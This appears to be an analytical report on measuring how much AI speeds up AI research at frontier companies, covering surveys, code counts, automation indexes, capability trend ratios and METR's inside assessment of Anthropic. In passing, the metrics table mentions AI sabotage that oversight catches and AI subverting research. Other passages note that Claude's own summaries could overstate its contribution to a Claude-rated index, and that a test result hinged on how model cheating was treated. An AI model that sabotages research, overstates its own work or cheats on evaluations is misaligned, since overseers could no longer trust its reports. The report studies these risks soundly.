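That condition can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a researcher used to spend four days a week on analysis, which AI does not speed up, and one day writing scripts, which it makes ten times faster. Her old week's work now takes 4.1 days, an uplift of 1.2. But because scripts are now so quick to write, she spends three days on analysis and two on scripts. Without AI, this new week's work would take 23 days, an uplift of 4.6. Both figures are correct, and the value of AI to her employer lies between them.

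Anthropic's wording points towards the lower answer, but the company suspects that many respondents did not think carefully about such subtleties. One reader of Redwood Research's blog considers questions about the speed of current work "relatively useless", because access to AI changes what work a company does. The reader suggested that outsiders write the survey they want and let the companies run it.

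By October 2026, staff answering informal polls on the company's internal Slack chat estimated the uplift at about twelvefold. Answering such polls is voluntary, and enthusiasts may be more likely to respond. In many chat polls, people can also see their colleagues' answers before giving their own.

Within a year, the reported uplift rose from two to four to twelve. These figures are not directly comparable, because each comes from a different group of people and the questions differed. Part of the rise may be real, since the models improved a lot. To measure it, Anthropic would have to ask the same people the same question every few months.

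An assessor inside the company could check a survey fairly easily with the exact wording, the list of everyone who was asked, and the raw answers. If the company withholds these, it could survey its most enthusiastic team a week after a new model arrives and publish the result as the view of its researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest hiring an outside organisation to run the survey by a standard procedure. That would prevent this selection, but people would still misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's study did by a factor of 1.5. They may also leave out gains on tasks that AI has taken over completely, because they may no longer think of those tasks as part of their job.

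### Counting code

Companies can count AI-written code without surveying staff. In its June essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80%, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because Anthropic's tracking software misses some of Claude's contributions, and some of the lines not credited to Claude come from automatic code generators.

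The share of code written by AI can rise without speeding up research. Suppose a researcher writes 100 lines a day by hand, and Claude begins adding 400 lines of tools she would not have bothered to write. Claude's share goes from zero to 80%, but her research may be no faster. Redwood Research guessed that even with AI writing 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

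Anthropic calls the essay's other count, the eightfold rise in code per engineer, "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of the extra code is for work nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the service through which other software uses its models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Customers presumably benefited, but without AI Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on this, so the fixes did not save four years of work on the next model. Even code that does serve research may have to wait for a reviewer or for chips. Kwa started from the same eightfold figure and allowed for some of this in estimating a 2.5-fold uplift.

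The essay also uses inconsistent baselines, comparing current output with 2021–2025 in one place and with 2024 in another. These are different claims because output had already begun to climb in 2025.

Outsiders can at least compare the two counts. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and up to 20% of it is not credited to Claude, the uncredited code could be as much as 1.6 times their total output in 2024. Engineers seem unlikely to be writing more code by hand than before, since one employee reported writing none for about five months. More likely, the tracking misses a good deal of Claude's work, or automatic generators produce much of the uncredited code. An assessor with access to the codebase's history could find out by examining a few hundred randomly chosen changes.

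### Anthropic's automation index

Code is only one part of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented an index intended to cover every part. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which is modeled on O\*NET, a database that breaks American jobs into tasks. Epoch listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research, such as monitoring a training run, and rated how far current AI automates each.

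| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Occasionally helps, for example with looking things up |
| 2 Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3 Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together |
| 4 Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
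| 5 Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic made its own, longer list of tasks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

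In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

The jump from 1% to 26% in six months could reflect a moderate improvement in Claude, without Claude having become 26 times as useful. A task moves from level 3 to level 4 when a person stops putting the pieces together and only supervises. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a moderate improvement could move them all over it at about the same time. The list of tasks may also distort the comparison. If Anthropic rated its February work against a list drawn from July, the list would include tasks that exist only because of AI and leave out any that had disappeared since February.

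The percentage of work that AI leads also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, and those 26 would take a person one hour each, while the other 74 would take eight hours each. AI then leads 26% of the tasks but only 4% of the working time. Weighting by compute or by importance to the next model would give different percentages. A company could raise its index without automating more work, by splitting the work that AI leads into smaller tasks or by changing the weights.

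The index can serve as a check on the staff polls if its percentages represent how long the work would take without AI. Claude leads 26% of the work, collaborates on about 64%, and does less on the remaining 10%. If AI makes the work it leads ten times faster, makes the work it collaborates on three times faster, and leaves the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law gives an overall uplift of about 3. That is close to the March poll and Kwa's estimate, but far below twelve. An uplift of twelve would require the part that AI doesn't speed up to be at most 8.3% of the work, even if everything else took no time. Claude may have taken over more work in the two months between the index and the polls, but the twelvefold figure more likely describes only the part of the job where AI helps most.

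### Claude as judge

Epoch concedes that its ratings are quite subjective. Anthropic's index has a further problem, because Claude rated Claude's share of the work. If the records come partly from Claude's own summaries of what it did, summaries that overstate its contribution could mislead the Claude model doing the rating. That model could also make the same mistakes as the model that did the work. And if Anthropic uses a newer Claude for each round of ratings, the ratings may change even when the work stays the same.

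An earlier experiment from *When AI builds itself* shows how much such results depend on what the judge can see. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher took a detour. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

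For the first test, Anthropic had chosen moments where the researcher's decision left room for improvement. When it repeated the test at 127 moments where the researcher's decision had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If one decision in five left room for improvement and the rest were strong, the models would win about 29% overall, so the 64% win rate in the first test is weak evidence about who usually makes better decisions. The second test also gives some evidence that the judge didn't simply prefer answers from AI, since such a judge would have favoured the models there too. A similar check would make the automation index more credible.

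In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary of the index for Korean programmers, Park writes that outside verification would need, among other things, a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. An assessor could do much of this by hand. Measuring a share of about 26% to within five percentage points takes roughly 300 randomly chosen tasks, or 2% of Anthropic's 15,000. People who don't know Claude's ratings would read the records of those tasks and assign their own levels. They should also interview some of the staff involved, because a record may leave out the conversation in which someone had the idea.

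Anthropic said in September that it planned to have outside evaluators monitor metrics like these. It also expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down, as its chief executive has proposed. A high index currently supports his case for slowing down, but an agreement would give companies a reason to underrate their models' work, since a low index could then serve as proof of compliance.

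### Fourteen things a company could measure

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026, half a year before Anthropic's index. The metrics cover automation itself, the pace of progress, and how well people can oversee the work. The table shows how far outsiders could estimate each one, how an assessor inside the company could check it, and how the company could game it.

| Metric | Estimate from outside | Audit from inside | Way to game it |
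|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tests | Yes, for released models | Rerun the tests | Omit weak results |
| 2. Trials comparing people, AI and both together | Only with outside volunteers | Check the random assignment and raw data | Pick tasks that suit AI |
| 3. Share of planted sabotage that oversight catches | No | Plant new sabotage | Plant obvious sabotage |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating | Yes, for released models | Run new tests | Train on the tests |
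| 5. Fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Roughly | Check training records | Choose a flattering benchmark |
| 6. Staff surveys | No | Run the survey independently | Choose whom to ask, and when |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | No | Compare answers with approval records | Play down AI's role |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | No | Check a sample of activity | Relabel activities |
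| 9. Defects in AI's work | Only defects that become public | Review a random sample again | Define "defect" narrowly |
| 10. Incidents of AI subverting research | Only disclosed incidents | Search the logs | Look less hard |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Headcount, roughly | Check payroll | Move people to other job categories |
| 12. How compute is divided | Roughly | Check logs from the computer clusters | Relabel jobs |
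| 13. Compute's share of research spending | Very roughly | Check the accounts | Move costs to other budgets |
| 14. What AI may do without approval | No | Compare the rules with the logs | Grant many exceptions |

Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how researchers spend their time by using AI software to recognise the activity on their screens. It would separate ordinary research, such as writing code or designing experiments, from directing AI and checking its output. A large shift towards directing and checking would be strong evidence of automation, though not of faster research. The software would miss ideas that people have away from their screens, and employees may not want their employer to monitor them this way. An assessor could check the software's labels against a sample of recordings. But debugging one's own code is hard to distinguish from reviewing an agent's code, so a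 company could classify a lot of time either way.

How a company divides its compute is harder to disguise, since AI companies track their expensive chips carefully. Chan and colleagues want to see how much goes to each stage of training, to experiments, to running models for internal use and to running them for customers. Comparing the last two helps to separate automation from growth. If both double, the company may simply have grown. If only internal use doubles, researchers are probably handing more work to AI, or the AI is using more compute for the same work.

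Anthropic has published figures of this kind for one week in July 2026. By Park's account, safety research received 6% of the compute used for AI research and 12% of the compute used for research that AI led. AI-led research therefore used at most about half of the compute for AI research that week, because the safety compute within the AI-led part can't exceed the total safety compute. Outsiders rarely have enough information to calculate even an upper limit.

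A single week may be unusual. If a large training run starts on Monday, safety's share falls even when the safety teams use as many chips as before. According to IT之家, Anthropic also points out that safety research generally needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor measure of effort. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. This is true of total compute, because someone can count the chips, but the purpose of each job is easier to misreport. Park proposes publishing the category definitions along with the figures and having someone rerun the classification on a random sample of jobs.

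Compute's share of research spending is the simplest of these metrics to calculate. A company that spends $600 million on research compute and $400 million on staff and everything else has a share of 60%. The share should rise as AI takes over work from people, but it would also rise, to 75%, if the price of chips doubled and nothing else changed. A bigger training run would raise it too. Auditors could check the underlying costs with ordinary accounting methods, if they made sure the company had not charged research chips to a product's budget. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the share together with data on how the company divides its compute, which would show whether the extra money went to training or to running models as researchers.

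Headcount can mislead in either direction. A company that employs fewer researchers than before may have automated some of their work or run short of money. A company with useful AI may hire more researchers, because each one becomes more valuable as long as some essential tasks still need a person. Outsiders can count many researchers on LinkedIn, and an assessor could check the payroll. Chan and colleagues also propose tracking inequality in researchers' performance, for example through their salaries or compute budgets, since a widening gap could mean that some people get far more out of AI than others. Headcount is probably more useful for explaining an acceleration, because it shows how much of the extra work could have come from extra people.

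Most of these metrics lag behind events, and they could miss the most important change. If AI did everything except choose the direction of research, and that one human task limited the pace, the metrics would show almost complete automation and perhaps little acceleration. If AI then learned to choose directions too, the metrics would barely change, though progress might speed up dramatically.

Even full access to the records may not settle the question. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

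### What other companies publish

OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how its researchers use agents. In its September report, OpenAI says that they use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and that their total use is growing faster than that of its other teams. OpenAI also reports that researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, and that the agents succeed more often at increasingly complex tasks. Counting experiments measures research more directly than counting lines of code, but it has a similar weakness, because a team that replaces one large experiment with ten small ones has run ten times as many and may have learned less.

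OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, which could fit either level 3 or level 4 on Epoch's scale. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the intern does more or less than Claude, which leads 26% of Anthropic's research. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and outsiders will need a much clearer definition to judge whether it has succeeded.

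Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in early 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code, according to Chan and colleagues. Yet Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up of its AI progress in October. The two statements cover different parts of the company and different months, but together they suggest that a high share of AI-written code does not necessarily mean AI progress is accelerating.

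Anthropic published its methods partly so that other companies could measure the same things. But the results won't be comparable if each company derives its task list from its own records. Epoch's list of tasks is public and belongs to none of the companies. Each company could rate its work against that list, weight the tasks by the time they would take without AI, and let a competitor's model check a sample of the ratings. To protect trade secrets, the companies would probably have to run that model on their own servers, which they could do if its weights were open.

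## Inferring acceleration from capability scores over time

Unlike surveys and code counts, which describe how a company works, capability scores measure the models it produces. If AI research has accelerated, new models should arrive sooner or improve more on old ones than they used to. Outsiders can look for this in the scores of released models without knowing who wrote the code or how, though the scores can't show what caused any change in pace.

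### Building a capabilities index

Any single benchmark saturates, often within a few years or even months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how Epoch AI gets around this in its index, the ECI, by joining many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that each model has a single ability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is then

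score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. How steeply the score rises with ability depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. One model takes only the easy benchmark and another takes only the hard one. Both score 73%, which means their abilities are 1 and 3, respectively. The index can therefore place the models two units apart even though they have no benchmark in common.

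The difficulties aren't known in advance, so a program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because the common scale depends on the same models being tested on several benchmarks.

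The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI chose a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on Epoch's. The score calculation doesn't use release dates, so it didn't force the trend to be linear.

A single number can't describe every strength of a model. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A company's score therefore depends on which benchmarks go into the index. The scale is least certain at the top, where few models have done well on the hardest benchmarks. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry,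 2026) says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses the same approach with different data. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial guide, says it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with Epoch's public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics matters more at the top of Epoch's. Outsiders can use the code Ho and colleagues published to recalculate an index from public scores, but they can't recalculate the AECI.

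### Two lines and a break date

To estimate acceleration, an analyst picks a break date, fits separate straight lines to the scores before and after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published estimates for more than one break date.

| Break at the release of | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
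| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Both rows use the same models and the same scores. Moving the break by less than three months hardly affects the earlier slope, which is based on about eight models, but it more than doubles the later one. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line is two months long and its slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. An error of two points in that model's score would change the slope by 12 points a year. If the line starts at Opus 4.5, four and a half months before Mythos Preview, the same error changes the slope by only about 5 points a year.

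The ratio also depends on the date assigned to the model. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview without fully releasing it, and Todd suggests one might add a month to account for this. Spreading the same gain over three months instead of two lowers the ratio from 4.3 to 2.9.

The slopes also differ between Anthropic's documents. In the system card for Opus 4.7, published nine days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic put the slope up to Opus 4.6 at about 13.6 points a year instead of 15.7. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. A second line from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would rise about 48 points a year, which gives a ratio of 3.6.

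Opus 4.7 scored one point above the old trend, within the error bars. Anthropic left it out of the ratio because it scored lower than Mythos Preview, and the calculation includes only models that set a new company record. This is a reasonable way to track the best a company can do, but it means that an ordinary model released after an exceptional one does not lower the estimate.

Todd considered two explanations for Mythos Preview most plausible. It could be a fluke, perhaps combined with Anthropic catching up. Or Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not keep repeating. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but said it could not show the public much evidence for this.

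### METR's estimate of 1.9

By November METR had several more models to work with, including some Anthropic had not released. It compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded overall that progress was "around twice" as fast for well-specified tasks, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

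An interval of this kind covers only the error in the ratio that comes from individual models scattering around the two lines. It assumes that the index, the break date, the choice of models and the straight-line trends are all correct. When METR varied its choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end of that range is far below the bottom of the interval, so the interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Neither range covers the possibility that progress is slower on work without clear answers. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks that have clear answers.

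dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, raises the possibility that the steeper line is only noise that happens to match what people already expected. But not everyone expected it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### A single jump or a faster climb

A one-off discovery can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose the scores of a company's models rise by 15 points a year, and halfway through one year a discovery adds 6 points at once. Scores then continue to rise at the old rate. A line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year rises by 24 points, so progress appears to be 1.6 times as fast as before. If another year passes without a jump, a line fitted to both years makes progress appear only 1.2 times as fast. Analysts therefore need models from well after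 the jump to distinguish it from a lasting acceleration.

Mowshowitz grants that, from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. METR's graph added later internal models, which were too far above the old trend to fit that explanation. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models.

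A jump may still account for part of the rise. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph with different lines, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the scores quite well. Assuming researchers' work sped up only ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, the later slope was 1.69 times the old one. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

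The redrawn graphs also suggest that two of the internal models may not be independent evidence. They have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same underlying models. If so, counting them separately makes the result look more certain than it is.

Analysts also have to date old and new models the same way. If they date the older models by public release but the newest by when staff first got them, two months before release, a gain that took twelve months would appear to have taken ten. The trend line would then look 1.2 times as steep.

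### Why the whole industry gives 1.4

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case its later models started from a higher level than the index shows and 1.9 is an overestimate. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Competitors' scores would then overstate their models' abilities, especially in the years when they led, making the industry's earlier progress look too fast and its acceleration too small. In that case, 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic.

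The same difference helps explain an apparent conflict over Mythos Preview. Todd reports that outside analysts found the model on trend on Epoch's index, while on Anthropic's it represented six months of progress in two months. As one of his readers pointed out, both results came from Anthropic's data. Ramez Naam had converted the scores to Epoch's scale to compare them with models from OpenAI and Google. A model can be far above its own company's trend but still on the industry's trend if the company was previously behind.

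nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments started in 2024, doubts that AI agents caused the change at all. The best scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. (These are models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.) But the speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's, and Anthropic's line didn't bend until late 2025, also by a factor of about 2. Each company therefore sped up once. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's change shouldn't simply be the same improvement in training, a year late. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

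The public data support the first part of this argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, using only the data up to a certain date, and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate. The study dates from April and provides little evidence about the months since.

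The second part is harder to test. Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so if it was late, it would have to have expanded this kind of training later than OpenAI did. Outsiders don't know how much compute either company spent on it, but they can follow the trend in OpenAI's scores. OpenAI's researchers also use agents all day, so if agents had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI's models should have started improving faster for a second time. nostalgebraist sees no second speed-up, but the effect may be too recent to appear in released models.

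Both explanations could be partly right. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and it attributes only the current pace mainly to AI. Better reasoning training could have sped up progress first, and help from AI could then have maintained or increased that pace. This would fit dprkay's guess that the pace rose in two steps.

METR's time horizons allow a rough check on the industry's pace. Ho and colleagues found that a steady yearly gain on their index goes with a steady doubling of the time horizon, so if the yearly gain doubled, the doubling time should halve. METR's January figure for the doubling time was about 4.3 months and its November figure was 3.6, so progress was only 1.2 times as fast. If the whole industry had doubled its pace, the November figure should have been closer to two months. But METR changed its tasks between the two figures,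 and if the November figure also averages over older models, it would understate a recent speed-up.

### Compute, hiring and tuning to benchmarks

Faster growth in training compute would also make the line steeper. METR, which saw Anthropic's internal figures, is confident that this is not the explanation. Outsiders have to use estimates, such as those Epoch AI publishes. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with about 10^27 operations, which is roughly on Epoch's long-run trend for the largest models. Even if he is right, that amount could still be well above Anthropic's own trend.

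dprkay points out a puzzle here. Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.7, which came out at almost the same time. If better methods made the difference, Anthropic could have used them in both models. One possible answer is that Mythos Preview was on the company's compute trend and Opus 4.7 was substantially below it, but only Anthropic's training records could confirm this.

Measures of compute efficiency can help separate progress due to better methods from progress due to more compute. Ho and colleagues used their index to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. If a model with a score of 140 takes 90 units of compute one year and 30 the next, methods have become three times as efficient. If that yearly factor stays at three while the best scores rise faster, the extra progress must come from more compute. If the factor rises, the extra progress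 comes from better methods.

Estimating a model's training efficiency from its capability scores works well only if its training compute is public. If analysts estimate a new model's compute at half its true value, its methods look twice as efficient as they are, so a threefold improvement could look sixfold. Even an accurate measure of efficiency would not show whether an idea came from a person or a model.

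Hiring could account for some of the improvement in methods. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mention it. One called it the biggest factor and the other called it one of the two biggest. To explain an acceleration, researcher numbers would have to be growing faster than before, since steady growth was already part of the earlier trend. Outsiders can roughly estimate headcount, but not how good the new researchers are. Another Anthropic researcher favoured a different explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders can't test it.

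Outsiders can more easily check for training aimed at benchmarks or very similar tasks. They can write new tests that no company has prepared for and see whether recent models improve as quickly on those. Epoch AI's study included one measure that companies had not focused on, WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration on it. This is some evidence that the speed-up is narrower than the index suggests, although Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models and could have missed a change.

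The benchmarks also change. dprkay suspects that an index may tend to produce straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do. Publishing the ratio with and without the newest benchmarks would help. Anyone can do this for the ECI, but only Anthropic can do it for the AECI.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

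Google also found that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, seemed to take a different view. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) summarises his interview with the Financial Times. Kavukcuoglu called AI's help a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their faster release, though he didn't claim that the process runs without people. Google had released four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between 13 October and 18 November.

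AI can be a major factor in progress without making it faster than it was last year. Suppose easy improvements are running out, so that without AI Google's models would have improved 20% more slowly this year than last, and AI made up exactly the difference. The internal index would rise at the same rate as last year, and Kavukcuoglu could still truthfully give AI much of the credit.

Releases can also be frequent when progress is steady. The four Gemini models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they are not four successive improvements on one model. Epoch AI also ran its tests with scores filled in for each day between record-setting models, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

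His statement about quality is harder to reconcile with the October report, in which Google attributed Argon's high score to compute and organisation. He may have been thinking mainly of the three later models, or speaking more loosely than Google would in a safety report, or Google may have changed its mind. Google could clear this up by publishing index scores for all four models.

Google's result doesn't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic either. The two companies may be improving at different rates, and they measured progress with different indexes. If Todd is right that the AECI leans towards coding and agent tasks, it gives more weight to the skills that companies have recently focused on in training. A broader index could then rise more steadily even if both companies had made the same progress.

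A finding of "no significant acceleration" also doesn't rule out a small one. METR's interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.5 times its central estimate. If Google's measurement were equally precise, a true acceleration of 1.2 would have an interval from about 0.9 to 1.8. That interval includes 1, so Google could not have distinguished the acceleration from a steady pace.

A fairer comparison would put both companies' models on one index, with the same break date and the same rule for which models count. Outsiders can already do this for released models with Epoch's data, but each company has released only a handful since October 2025. The comparison would also leave out the internal models that raised METR's estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. METR's graph labels those models only with names such as "Model 4". Google could add its internal models to a shared index in the same way, giving a date and a score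 for each without describing how it made them.

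## Outside assessors working inside the companies

METR could put Anthropic's unreleased models on its graph because Anthropic had given it inside access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at the company, read internal records and questioned researchers. METR called the access to data on AI research unprecedented. Its findings are the best outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up a leading company's research, but the public can't see most of the evidence that persuaded METR.

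### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny, the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took some 27 person-weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. METR's own list of what was reviewed, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results.

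Brinsa considered the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees one of the most useful records. Analysts usually date a model by its public release, but some models are never released. The internal date lets analysts place those models on the same timeline as the others.

According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so their scores came from Anthropic. Small decisions in testing can change a result a great deal. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the result depended heavily on how cheating was treated. METR could not rerun Anthropic's tests on the unreleased models to look for similar problems.

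Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, although METR got more than it had expected. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. Anthropic has published such figures for a single week in July, and the check might have shown whether that week was typical.

METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it mostly used for data analysis. Its home page says that several AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for engineering and research as well as evaluations. Losing a company's goodwill could therefore disrupt METR's other engineering and research as well as an assessment.

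The team also had a more personal conflict of interest, because one member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Such conflicts will be hard to avoid, because AI companies want to hire people who can interpret their training records.

### Ruling out training compute

Before crediting AI with the acceleration, METR had to consider whether Anthropic had begun to use more chips for training. METR had the company's figures for training compute in each area, so it could compare how fast compute grew before and after October 2025.

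This explanation is easy to rule out. If training compute and methods each normally improve threefold a year, as in the example in the background section, then doubling the pace without faster improvement in methods would take a 27-fold increase in training compute in a year, which anyone with the company's records would notice.

A smaller contribution from training compute is harder to exclude. If training compute had grown fourfold instead of threefold, the faster growth would account for about 13% of the doubling. Lorica summarizes METR as finding that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, which is compatible with a contribution of this size. The finding also doesn't show how much the chips that researchers use for experiments contributed. Tadepalli raised the role of those chips as an objection to crediting AI with most of the speed-up.

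### Where the 80% comes from

METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. The estimate applies to October 2026, not the whole preceding year, because METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate and AI causes 80% of the increase, they would still improve at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. But both numbers could be far off. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. If it were 1.3 times and AI caused half of the increase, AI would add 15% to the old rate. If it were 3 times and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would add 160%.

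Cotra points out that readers can't see how METR reached 80%, because Anthropic redacted the reasons. She works at METR but was not part of the team and has not seen the unredacted report.

An assessor could estimate such a share by listing everything else that changed, estimating how much each change contributed, and crediting AI with the remainder. AI would then also get credit for the effect of any cause missing from the list. Anthropic's researchers themselves named other causes, such as hiring.

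An assessor could also look for ways AI has directly changed the work. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. AI could plausibly speed up discovery this way, but the evidence would be stronger with a count of how many of the extra ideas worked. METR gave little weight to the twelvefold uplift from the Slack polls, which staff answered by clicking emoji.

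AI still seems to provide most of this help by assisting people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

The 80% is best read as the opinion of a few well-informed people. Most but not all of the team shared the main conclusion about the pace, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. The team was unlikely to reach a precise answer in eleven weeks of access when people with years of inside knowledge disagreed.

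### What METR saw but could not describe

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could discuss includes scores for internal models under neutral names, quotations from researchers, and the poll results. Bot Mutiny reports that the evidence METR had to leave out includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

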